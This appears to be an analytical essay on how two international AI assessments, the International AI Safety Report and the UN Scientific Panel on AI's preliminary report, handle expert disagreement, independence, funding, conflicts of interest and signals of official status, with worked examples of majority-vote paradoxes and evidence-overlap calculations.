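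The disclaimers in the series have become more precise. In May 2024, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair". Taken literally, this meant that Bengio, as Chair, rejected a text he was ultimately responsible for. Bengio and colleagues avoid this in the 2026 edition by adding the word "necessarily".

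All these formulas concern the report as a whole, so readers learn very little from them about any single finding. Suppose each of the UN Panel's 40 members rejects a tenth of the findings but broadly agrees with the report. If the objections are spread evenly, each finding has 36 supporters, but if all the members reject the same findings, a tenth of the findings have no supporters. The real pattern will lie somewhere between these extremes, and readers cannot tell where from the disclaimer.

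### Why majority votes can produce an inconsistent report

Asking the authors about each finding separately and publishing whatever the majority accepts can go wrong even when every author reasons perfectly.

Take three invented authors, Ana, Ben and Carla, who are writing about AI and cyberattacks. They agree that the risk is serious if, and only if, AI models can guide a beginner through an attack and the existing safeguards do not stop this. They vote as follows:

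| | Models can guide a beginner through an attack | Safeguards do not stop this | The risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the report gives the majority view on each claim, readers will read that models can guide beginners through attacks, that safeguards do not stop this, and that the risk is not serious. This contradicts the condition that all three authors accepted at the start. The editors might not notice the contradiction if the report covers capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters.

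Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell one of their cases, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. One majority finds that there was a valid contract and a different majority finds a breach, but only one judge finds both, so two of the three would find the defendant not liable. In their second example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a majority of two to one, but nobody wants to give up the pay rise. In the same way, a panel could publish every premise of a conclusion that none of its members accepts, by reporting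 the majority view on each one.

List and Pettit proved that no other voting rule solves the problem in general if it meets some modest conditions. The rule must work for any combination of rational views that members may hold, give each member equal weight, and treat all claims alike, so that if a level of support is enough to pass one claim, it is enough to pass any other. For every claim, the group must also accept either the claim or its denial, and its position must contain no contradiction and include whatever follows from it.

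The proof for three authors is short. Because members and claims are treated equally, only the number of supporters counts, so two votes are either enough to pass any claim or enough to pass none. If two votes are enough, the group contradicts itself, because it accepts both of Ana's premises and also accepts, on Ben and Carla's votes, that they are not both true. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects the claim that models can guide beginners. It has to take a position, so it must accept the denial, which only Carla supports. One vote is then enough for any claim, so Ana's vote alone makes the group accept that both premises are true, although it has already rejected one of them.

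The authors must therefore give something up. They could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, but then the report would describe the risk as serious although only Ana believes it is. They could vote only on the conclusion, but then they would have no agreed reasons to print. Or they could give up equal weight and let a chair decide, as Bengio's series does. A chair can keep the premises and the conclusion consistent with each other, but the resulting text may not be what most of the contributors believe.

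Another way out is to require a larger majority and to make no claim without one. In its proposal for the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that an Advisory Council should be able to amend the wording, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. Two thirds is not quite enough, because in the example both premises and the denial of the conclusion each have exactly two votes out of three. More than two thirds would work, because if fewer than a third of the members reject each of these three claims, at least one member must accept all three, which no consistent person can do. For an argument with *k* premises the majority has to be larger than *k*/(*k* + 1), so the workers, with three premises, would need more than three quarters. Arguments about AI risk tend to have many steps, and the required majority approaches unanimity as the steps increase. The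 report would also make no claim on some of the questions that governments most want answered.

A panel can sometimes vote safely without a special majority. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox disappears if the members can be lined up so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. Suppose Carla, who doubts the models' abilities, also believed that the safeguards work. The line would then run from Ana through Ben to Carla, and the majority would hold that models can guide beginners, that safeguards stop this, and that the risk is not serious. These three views are consistent. So a panel that divides neatly into worried and unworried members can vote claim by claim. The paradox can arise when members are unworried for different reasons, which seems likely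 in a group of forty people from many disciplines.

### Ways of showing disagreement

The case of Ana, Ben and Carla is also useful for comparing the ways editors can present a disagreement they cannot resolve.

Authors who disagree often say nothing about it in the report. They drop the disputed claim or weaken it until nobody objects, which produces sentences such as "AI may in some circumstances contribute to cyber risk". A government learns nothing from such a sentence, and readers cannot tell whether the authors agreed, failed to agree, or never discussed the matter. Editors who leave a question out can at least list it among those on which the authors reached no common position.

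The next step up is to use phrases such as "experts disagree". The interim report has a bad and a good example on the same page. Bengio writes that some experts think a slowdown in progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. The reader does not learn how many experts hold each view or why. On large-scale risks such as AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, he explains that different views often stem from different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast capabilities will advance. An official who reads this knows what to ask next. The UK government's procedures require this kind of explanation, since authors must acknowledge "where and why" experts disagree.

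The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes a more formal approach. According to Bommasani, IPCC authors aim for reasoned agreement and do not vote. Where they cannot agree, they use their standard likelihood scale, which expresses uncertainty well but can hide disagreement. If forty authors all put the chance of an event at 50%, the verdict is "about as likely as not". The verdict may be the same if twenty say 5% and twenty say 95%, even though half the panel must then be badly wrong. Bommasani adds that IPCC authors may describe alternative interpretations, and that the reports come with comments recording the dissent of authors or reviewers.

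Signed dissents show who objects and to what. The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee to the panel. In the first, he objects that the tone is "excessively negative". He accepts that Bengio and the writers describe the future of AI as open, but fears that their language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers would then take the report less seriously. In the second, he asks for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover fundamental rights assessments, whose absence he calls a significant omission.

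The editors did print a national panel member's dissent, but the presentation has weaknesses. The entries are paraphrases labelled "Ciarán Seoighe (Ireland)", so a hasty reader could take them for the position of the Irish government. The report includes no reply from the writers. Both entries are about tone and scope, and neither disputes a finding about what AI systems can do. The contributors did disagree about such findings, since they write in the executive summary and again in the conclusion that "we continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". But the procedures allowed only the advisory panel to record a dissent, and not the writers or the senior advisers, who included some of the most prominent researchers involved. Every named disagreement in the report therefore comes from a single member of the 32-member panel.

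The January 2025 edition followed the same procedures, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) web page. The 2026 edition's table of contents has no entry for differing views, and Bengio and colleagues do not mention the option to include them in their account of how they worked. Perhaps every panel member was content, or perhaps nobody offered them the option. The published procedures covered only the interim report and the first full edition, so they do not show which explanation is right.

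Dissents also work badly when many authors object. If Ana, Ben and Carla derived their conclusion from the premises, two of the three would have to dissent from it.

For larger splits, editors can set out rival positions side by side. Bengio's interim report does this for the question of whether general-purpose AI systems can ever be completely fair. It describes mathematical results suggesting that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and studies that find trade-offs between fairness and accuracy or privacy. It also describes the opposing view of researchers who accept that there are theoretical limits but argue that practical solutions exist, citing experiments in which developers reduced disparities without a significant loss of accuracy. The reader gets the reasons and references for both positions, but no indication of how many researchers hold each one. Giving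 two positions equal length makes them look equally strong, even if one has far more supporters.

This format suits the three invented authors. Ben and Carla both think the risk is not serious, Ben because the safeguards work and Carla because the models are not good enough. If a company released its model without safeguards, only Ben would change his mind. A minister who heard only that most authors saw no serious risk might decide that safeguards were unnecessary, although Ben's case depends on them.

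Published votes would show the size of each camp, but totals alone would confuse readers, since the three authors' votes of 2–1, 2–1 and 1–2 look like a mistake. The editors would have to print each member's answers to all the connected questions, though they could leave out the names. Even then, a vote of 24 to 16 in the UN Panel would not measure opinion among AI researchers, because the Assembly wanted a body balanced by country and discipline, which is not a random sample of the field.

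The most laborious method is for opponents to write a text together, stating what they disagree about and which future evidence would change their minds. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of such a collaboration between people who were worried about AI risk and people who were not. Ana and Ben could agree on a test in which beginners try to get help with an attack from a model with its safeguards on. Ana and Carla would need a test with the safeguards off. Governments would learn which experiments to fund. The method takes months, though, and it works less well for disputes about the distant future, because tests in the next few years may not change either side's mind much.

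### The charge that the UN Panel smooths over disagreement

A week after the UN Panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden criticised how it handles disagreement. The Panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that its members present a "smoothed broad consensus". They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable precisely because it can make contested questions visible. The rest of their article is mainly about the Panel's independence.

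They misquote the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that each of the forty members rejects at least one. The Panel's members wrote only that nobody "is expected to" endorse every point, so some may well endorse them all.

The charge holds up better against the executive summary, the part that most officials will read. There, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names no question on which its members, or researchers in general, disagree. The members write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In May 2024, Bengio's team had written that experts had no consensus on how likely the most severe risks were or when they might occur. Two more years of evidence may have narrowed that disagreement. But a reader who compares the two texts, both produced with Bengio as chair or co-chair, cannot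 tell whether experts now agree or the summary omits their disagreement.

It is harder to show that anyone deliberately played down a disagreement. Tucker and colleagues do not name a dispute that the Panel discussed but left out, and outsiders could hardly find one without records of the meetings. The short time for writing would explain an omission at least as well, because describing a disagreement fairly takes longer than leaving it out. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that declared a "majority consensus" in 2024, and the article discloses her membership.

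They ask the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus, how it handles minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its replies to expert feedback. Where there is no consensus, they want the Panel to set out the competing positions, with the basis for each, and to use standard terms for the strength of the evidence. The threshold would be the easiest of these to publish. If "broad consensus" means that at least 30 of the 40 members accept each finding, the Panel can say so in one sentence.

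### Should authors aim for consensus at all?

The argument for consensus is that it gives a report authority. Governments that disagree with one another need a common starting point, and a report with several answers lets each of them pick the one it prefers. The IPCC is the usual model. Bommasani links its assessments to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and argues that policymakers can act on a consensus only if it is credible, meaning that experts reached it through a legitimate process, from evidence and without outside pressure. The treaties had many causes, so they are weak evidence that consensus in particular persuaded governments. Printed dissents can mislead, however. In the interim report, one person's complaint about tone has its own page while the agreement of 31 others takes up no space, and a company that wanted to delay regulation could quote the complaint.

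Pressure for consensus also has a drawback, which Bommasani's definition of scientific consensus helps to explain. He defines it as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. A panel that meets for three months can find out whether such a consensus exists but cannot create one. Where the evidence has not accumulated, as with beginners and cyberattacks, an agreed sentence results from negotiation, and the members most willing to hold out influence it most. A strict unanimity rule makes this worse, since a single member can then refuse to sign unless the wording is made vaguer.

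Agreement also carries more weight when the authors were free to disagree in print. Suppose that four of 40 members object to a finding and each has a 50% chance of recording a dissent. If they decide independently, the chance that no dissent appears is about 6%, so a report without dissents is good evidence that fewer than four members objected. If the rules forbid dissents, their absence is no evidence of agreement. It is also little evidence if objectors are afraid to dissent. If each of the four has only a one in ten chance of doing so, no dissent appears about two times in three.

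A report can therefore have the authority of a consensus and still be open about dissent, provided that its authors state a common position where the evidence supports one and give rival positions where it does not. For shared findings, the Council on Foreign Relations' arrangement, in which members give a general endorsement and any of them may dissent, seems better than the arrangement in either of the two main AI reports. The UN Panel could adopt it without any change to its mandate.

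Whether anyone uses such a right depends on the details. Members of Bengio's panel could record a view only on a near-final draft, when the writers had little time to respond. An earlier deadline would give the writers time to resolve an objection or print a reply beside it. Experts who work for a ministry or depend on government grants may not want their names on a dissent. The secretariat could check that the objector is a member and print the objection unsigned, but readers then couldn't judge the objector's expertise.

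## What makes an assessment independent, and how can a report show it?

Experts who depend on a government or a company for their income may soften a finding without anyone asking them to. Readers cannot see this happen, so they have little evidence for judging authors' claims of independence. But they can look for the answers to seven factual questions.

| Question | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report |
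|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | The chair, under rules from 2024 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who pays? | UK government as commissioner; no published breakdown | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; no amounts |
| Who employs the secretariat? | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN bodies, under the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
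| Who decides the text? | The writing team under its chair | The 40 members |
| Who can delay or block publication? | No published rule in the front matter | The Panel is responsible for publication |
| Whose evidence do the authors use? | Published research, including company analyses | Published research, including company analyses |
| What interests do the authors hold? | Employers listed, no declarations | Countries listed, declarations unpublished |

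Independence in one respect does not make up for a lack of it in another. Authors may have editorial independence, meaning they can decide the content without anyone's approval, and still draw a salary from a company whose products they assess. Independence also does not guarantee accuracy, since a panel with no outside ties could still misread the evidence.

### The Umeå criticism and the UN's safeguards

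Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who accused the UN Panel of smoothing over disagreement, spent most of their article on the Panel's independence. They treat independence from industry and independence from states separately, and argue that the Panel's documents address neither. They complain that the Panel published no donation amounts and no declarations of individual members' interests, that it relies on evidence from AI developers, and that it does not explain how it chose its priorities. They add that none of this is evidence of capture, that is, of outside interests controlling the Panel.

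The UN has safeguards for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the panel's FAQ, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, and the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Members are also "experts on mission", a UN legal status with its own rules of conduct. The panel says each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions "from any Government or other source".

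The critics' general claim therefore goes too far. The absence of UN review protects the Panel from state influence, and the promise not to take instructions covers companies as well as governments. But outsiders have to take most of this on trust, and the safeguards have no bearing on some of the seven questions.

### Who appoints the authors and who pays them

Governments had some influence over who joined the Panel, since the Secretary-General gave "due consideration to nominations from Member States" in drawing up his list, according to the FAQ. A few governments speak of members almost as their own. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, Brazil's representative said that Teresa Ludermir embodied the approach to AI that Brazil had consistently advocated. The source is the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing…* (2026), an automatic transcript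 that may contain errors. This praise does not show that Brazil influenced Ludermir, but it does show why members need a rule against taking instructions.

In Bengio's series, the chair chooses the writers, at least under the procedures the UK government published in 2024. This keeps governments out of the choice but makes the range of opinion on the team depend on one person.

The Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund (part of the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation), for "financial and in-kind contributions". It does not give amounts or conditions, or say who gave money and who gave services. The members held their one in-person meeting in Madrid in April, so Spain may have paid for the venue, but the report does not confirm this.

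The amounts matter because a list of four donors does not show how much the Panel depends on each. One measure of this is the effective number of funders, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the funding. If four donors each give 25%, the sum is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one gives 70% and the others 10% each, the sum is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9. The Panel would be in a much weaker position in the second case, because losing its main donor would probably stop the work.

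A donor may not order a finding, but the UN's safeguards do not stop it from declining to pay for next year's meetings. In June, Bengio told the Assembly that further in-person meetings would be vital and asked governments to keep funding them. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody can connect one government's money with a particular output. Paying for the Panel from the UN's regular budget would spread the cost further. But member states vote on that budget, so a majority that disliked a report could cut the Panel's funds.

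The same complaint applies to the International AI Safety Report, which the Umeå researchers do not discuss. Its front matter has no budget. In the disclaimer, Bengio and colleagues refer to "the governments that have supported its development" without saying which governments gave what. If the UK pays for nearly everything, the effective number of funders is close to 1.

The critics also have funders. A note at the end of the article discloses that the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation support work at their lab, and the publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network. These notes do not give amounts either.

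### Who employs the secretariat

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Under-Secretary-General for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. His office has its own policy mandate, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the scientific work. The UN says in the FAQ that the secretariat does not direct that work.

The three drafting staff are partly separate from the secretariat. They answer to the Panel on substance, but according to a footnote in the report, they must keep to the secretariat's timelines and share with it the content they produce. Gill's office therefore has no right to change the text but can see it early. The secretariat also includes two people responsible for fundraising and logistics, so the office that organises the Panel's work also raises its money.

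Two passages show why a stricter separation would help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains its distinct position partly by starting from "the premise that the United Nations is the foremost global forum" on such risks. It also suggests that the Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General proposed, may help countries pool resources. The members may sincerely believe both, but the secretariat belongs to the UN, and readers cannot tell from the report who first wrote these passages.

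Bengio's report has a similar problem, because most of its secretariat works for the UK government, which commissioned it. The staff at Mila make the project less dependent on the government but more dependent on Bengio, who chairs it and founded Mila.

### Who decides the text and when it appears

Both groups claim full discretion over their content. In June, Bengio explained the UN Panel's procedure to the Assembly. At the Madrid meeting, the members had discussed what would happen if one person's strong disagreement with a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would review the complete text at the end and give a "go" or "no-go". An objector could not veto the report, but the disagreement would appear at the end of it. Nobody used this option.

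The Panel thus already had something like the right to dissent that the Council on Foreign Relations gives its task forces, though the Panel's disclaimer doesn't mention it. The lack of printed dissents is therefore more informative than it would otherwise be, but it is still weak evidence that every member accepted a given finding, since a member who rejected one could reasonably have voted "go" on the report as a whole.

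A small editorial group made urgent decisions about the text. It included at least one volunteer from each of the seven working groups, and any member could attend its meetings. The UK's representative asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how panellists and non-panellists had shared the drafting. Co-chair Maria Ressa replied that drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the language. According to the United Nations transcript, neither co-chair said whether the method would be published.

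AI companies have different roles in the two projects. Bengio's team let companies, including several whose models it assesses, comment on its draft, but had no writers from the leading developers. The UN Panel did not ask companies to review its draft, but its members include people from the private sector, who could help decide the text. The EU's representative told the Assembly that many members had affiliations with "major tech companies, AI labs, or national research institutes".

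Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the Panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC, where delegates approve the summary line by line. The UN has answered this on paper, since its FAQ rules out UN approval and the Panel's disclaimer makes the Panel responsible for "the content and publication of the report". In Bengio's series, the front matter does not say who sets the publication date or who could postpone it. The UK government owns the copyright and employs most of the secretariat, so it could probably delay a report, though there is no sign that it has.

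Governments can also influence a report through its deadline. Bengio's report came out in time for a summit in India, and the Panel's report came out in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The Panel had little choice about its deadline, and the short time limited how much its members could cover.

The Panel's control over its own agenda is less certain. It may choose the subjects of its thematic briefs, but it also writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". At the June briefing, the EU suggested nine subjects for briefs. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would include concrete recommendations, while India warned against policy prescription. Bengio answered that the Panel would not make recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. His answer is only modest evidence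 of independence, since the mandate already rules out prescribing policy.

### Evidence from AI developers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel's own claims about capabilities rest heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months.

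The charge is only partly fair. The doubling estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and does not sell them. The Panel's graph of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute. "Adjacent" fits Scale AI better, because it supplies training data to developers. The Panel cites Scale AI for the finding that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

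Documents written by developers also differ in how far readers can rely on them. The Panel cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that the companies set their own risk thresholds, and a company's policy is the best source for what that policy contains. The Panel also cites Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used its model. That account is harder to rely on because outsiders cannot see the company's records.

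No panel could entirely avoid evidence that depends on AI developers. For example, the Panel describes a method of checking whether a model is being honest by reading its internal activity. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Assessors therefore need to say where each piece of evidence comes from and how much they trust it. In their summary of recent developments, Bengio and colleagues give the source in the sentence itself, attributing the evidence on AI in cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies". A reader can then discount the claim without looking up a reference. The Panel could do the same, and add whether anyone outside the company had checked the result.

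### What interests the authors hold

The Panel's members have to disclose their interests, but the July report does not include those disclosures. It gives each member's country but not their employer, so a reader who wants to know which members work for AI companies has to look up all 40. Bengio's report is more useful because it lists an institution for almost every contributor. Neither report lists shareholdings, consultancies or research grants, which are also interests.

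When the EU asked how the Panel manages conflicts, Ressa said that disclosures were ongoing, that members had agreed confidentiality arrangements, and that attendance at meetings and access to documents were strictly limited. Members raise concerns about undue influence with one another. In the United Nations transcript, she distinguishes interference from interest, which she considers healthy in a field where everyone has a stake. These measures go further than those in the FAQ, but they are all internal to the Panel, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has had to step back from work on a passage.

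Tucker and colleagues describe how three other bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, is the most open of the three, and the IPCC is the least open.

| Body | How it handles declarations | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Searchable database of individual forms | The declared interests of a named expert |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure ahead of meetings and reports | The interests disclosed for that meeting or report |
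| IPCC | Confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews | That a procedure exists |
| UN Panel | Ongoing disclosure, without publication | That members have a duty to disclose |

The UN Panel is closest to the IPCC, though neither the FAQ nor the report mentions a committee that reviews the forms. Tucker and colleagues recommend itemised public declarations, a standing committee, and rules on when members must withdraw from a decision (recusal).

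The EMA's system suits its work because an expert's tie is usually to one company and the decision is usually about one medicine, so the agency can exclude that expert and still have plenty of others. Exclusion is harder in an assessment of AI in general, because an employee of any large developer has a stake in many of the findings. For example, a table in the Panel's report compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and adapt. Under "developer's ability to mitigate misuse", proprietary models get "maximum but currently insufficient" and open-weight models "almost none". This comparison benefits a member whose employer sells access to a closed model and harms one whose employer releases open weights. The Panel would lose their expertise if it excluded both from the whole report, but it would lose very little by excluding them only from the final decision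 on that table.

Confidentiality can be justified because members may disclose more if only a committee reads the form, and because opponents can use published personal details against them. Ressa told the Assembly that she had received an average of 90 hate messages an hour and that her government had tried to jail her. A reasonable compromise would be to publish employers, paid work, research funders and holdings in AI companies, and to share family and other private matters only with the committee. If readers knew that a member owned shares in a developer, they could not tell from that whether it had affected her judgement, but they would know which passages to read more carefully.

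Interests can also be intellectual. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and both the Panel's FAQ and the front matter of his report mention the organisation. People who have spent years on a problem tend to think it important, and this applies equally to members who study children's rights, minority languages or loss of control.

### How the Panel chose its priorities

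Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They object that without a stated method for ranking topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgement or a side effect of who was on the Panel. They do not doubt the members' integrity.

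The table of contents gives only limited support to the claim about emphasis. Two of the eight findings in the main evidence chapter are about capabilities advancing faster than measurement and AI agents. Others concern market concentration, unequal access, languages, shared reality and human rights. In the chapter on separate domains, AI science gets about four pages, human rights and democracy about three, and the economy about one. The executive summary supports the critics better, since it describes possible catastrophic outcomes in some detail.

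Bengio had already partly explained to the Assembly how the Panel chose its subjects. The members as a whole picked the seven themes they considered most pressing for policy, then ranked the working groups and joined those where they could contribute most. He explained who chose the subjects, but not how they compared them. His account may even strengthen the critics' point, because a group's output depends partly on who joins it. The Panel could answer most of these questions by publishing the list of themes it considered, with a sentence explaining why for each one it dropped or shortened.

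### Are the two reports independent of each other?

At least three people, Bengio, Schölkopf and Ludermir, have roles in both reports. The Safety Report's front matter refers readers to a website for the names of its advisory panel, so other Panel members may have commented on the draft.

The overlap extends to the evidence. The UK, which commissioned the Safety Report, asked in June how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would avoid duplicating it. Ressa answered that the Panel had "relied upon the synthesis" in that report. For example, the Panel cites the Safety Report for the claims that several AI systems achieved gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The Panel's references list the Safety Report under two different numbers, which makes one source look like two. They also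 include papers by members of Bengio's writing group, such as Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

A reader who finds the same claim in both reports may take the second as confirmation of the first. The strength of that confirmation depends on how often the second group checked claims for itself, much as agreement among experts is stronger evidence when their errors are less correlated.

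Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone examines it, and that a careful panel publishes it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If one panel publishes the claim, the odds that it is true rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second panel, working separately and using different evidence, also publishes it, the odds rise to 16:1, or about 94%.

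Now suppose that the second panel adopts the first panel's claim half the time and checks it independently the other half. It then publishes the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4, which brings them to 6:1, or a probability of about 86%. If the second panel always adopted the first panel's claim, its agreement would not change the odds.

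The figures are invented, and the true share of claims that the UN Panel adopted without checking is unknown. It is probably well below half for the whole report, since much of the text covers subjects that Bengio's team left out, such as languages and agriculture. On those subjects, there is no second report to confirm the Panel's claims. The Panel's members also brought their own knowledge to the shared claims, and at least some of them would have noticed an obvious error.

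Unlike agreement, disagreement counts as much in this calculation as it would from a completely separate panel. If the second panel leaves out a claim that the first panel printed, it must have checked for itself, because a panel that adopted the claim would have printed it. The omission has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it is false, which divides the odds by 4, as an omission by a separate panel would. So if the UN Panel had examined a claim in the Safety Report and rejected it, the rejection would count as much as one from a separate panel. In practice, omissions are hard to interpret, since the Panel may have left a claim out for lack of space.

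Some overlap is sensible, because two teams reading the same thousand studies would waste much of their time. For its first full report in 2027, the Panel could cite the original studies instead of Bengio's summary of them. It could also ask members with no role in his series (at most 37 people) to check the shared claims against those studies.

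## How should a report show its official status?

A report has official status if a government or an international body adopts the finished text as its own. This is separate from the report's independence, which depends on who controls it while the authors write it. A ministry could leave its experts alone and then adopt their report in full, or press for changes throughout and never adopt the result.

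Judging by their front matter, no government or UN body has adopted either of the two main AI reports. Readers have trouble seeing this, though, because several signs around each report suggest that one has.

### What each signal establishes

Publishers include most of these signs for other reasons. A copyright line shows whom to ask for permission to copy, and a series number helps librarians file the text.

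| Signal | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names no author and no government | Names the Panel and calls the text preliminary |
| Copyright line | "© Crown owned 2026" | "Copyright © 2026 United Nations" |
| Contact for enquiries | An email address at a UK ministry | United Nations Publications |
| Forewords | The chair, a UK minister, an Indian minister | None |
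| Website | The report's own | The UN's |
| Whose views, according to the disclaimer | Not necessarily those of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government | Not those of the UN |

The word "Crown" probably misleads more readers than any other in the table. *Crown copyright*, a guide from the National Archives, which manages the British government's copyright, distinguishes Crown copyright from Crown-owned copyright. The first covers works that ministers and civil servants make in the course of their duties. The second covers works that the government commissions from other people and whose copyright it then secures by contract. The line in Bengio's report therefore suggests outside authors, but few people who haven't worked in British government would read it that way.

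A department has a practical reason to own the copyright in a text it commissions. Without it, The National Archives warns, the department may need the author's permission to reuse the text. The department could instead leave the copyright with the author and make sure that the text is published under an open licence. Bengio's report is already under the Open Government Licence, so the UK could probably have kept the Crown out of the copyright line without losing much. The UN, by contrast, requires written permission for commercial copying. In both cases, owning the copyright does not show that the owner agrees with the findings.

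A series number is even weaker evidence of endorsement. The UK government numbered the January 2025 edition DSIT 2025/001, after the initials of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By October 2025, GOV.UK, the government's website, was sending readers to a separate site for the series. The *Second key update*, from that November, still has a DSIT research series number, DSIT 2025/042. DSIT (2025) prints that number on the same page as the disclaimer about governments' views.

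A number can also mark a text as official in a strict sense. *Publications*, the manual for people who edit GOV.UK, defines an "official document" as one that the government has presented to Parliament. Some of these documents have a command paper number or a House of Commons number, both of which are different from a departmental research number.

The report has moved to a new website, so the GOV.UK page for the 2025 edition now has a notice that "this publication was withdrawn", followed by a link to the new site. Scientific journals withdraw papers that contain serious errors, so a hurried researcher might think Bengio's team had retracted the report.

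A logo shows that its owner has lent its name, but organisations also lend their names to events that they merely sponsor. The IPCC has rules for this. A meeting may be called an IPCC workshop only if the IPCC's member governments or one of its working groups agreed to it in advance. When the IPCC decides whether to co-sponsor someone else's meeting, one factor is whether the organisers will print a notice at the front of the proceedings saying that co-sponsorship does not imply endorsement.

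### Ministers' forewords

The 2026 report has forewords by Bengio; Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for AI and Online Safety; and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. Both ministers had an obvious reason to appear, since Narayan's department commissioned the report and India hosted the summit where the organisers were to present it.

A minister's foreword is the minister's own statement, but it appears in a report that makes no specific policy recommendations. Vaishnaw writes that "responsible openness" of AI models and fair access to computing power and data are essential. Many experts would agree, but these are policy positions, and the findings begin only a few pages later. He also writes that the edition reviews impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power, but only the first two have their own sections in Bengio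 and colleagues' table of contents.

Under the GOV.UK manual, editors should link a minister to a publication if the minister has had "direct involvement with the content", such as by writing a foreword. Anyone who followed such a link to a report by independent authors could reasonably wonder how the minister was involved.

The UN Panel's co-chairs kept their own opinions further from the findings. The preliminary report has no foreword, and their "personal message" is a separate item on the Panel's website. The Safety Report's organisers could also publish the ministers' texts separately, or at least state above them that the writing team had no part in them.

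### Why the signals conflict

The signals seem contradictory because some concern who owns the text, some who wrote it and some who endorses it. The General Assembly created the Panel, the UN owns the report and handles permissions, and the Panel's 40 members wrote it. None of this commits the UN to the findings, so the disclaimer is compatible with everything on the copyright page. But a reader needs both pages to understand the report's official status.

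The two disclaimers also differ in strength. The word "necessarily" in Bengio's leaves open the possibility that all the supporting governments agree with the text. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI omit that qualifier and state that the report "does not represent the views of the United Nations". But they place this statement with a much longer paragraph about place names, company names and treaties, and the usual UN notice on the legal status of territories appears twice in the front matter. Someone skimming the disclaimer may well take all of it for routine legal text.

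The UK is prominent in the Safety Report because it has been providing the secretariat. According to the GOV.UK page on the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, the UK agreed with the participating countries to keep doing so "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The copyright line and contact address in the 2026 edition are what one would expect if no such home had yet been agreed.

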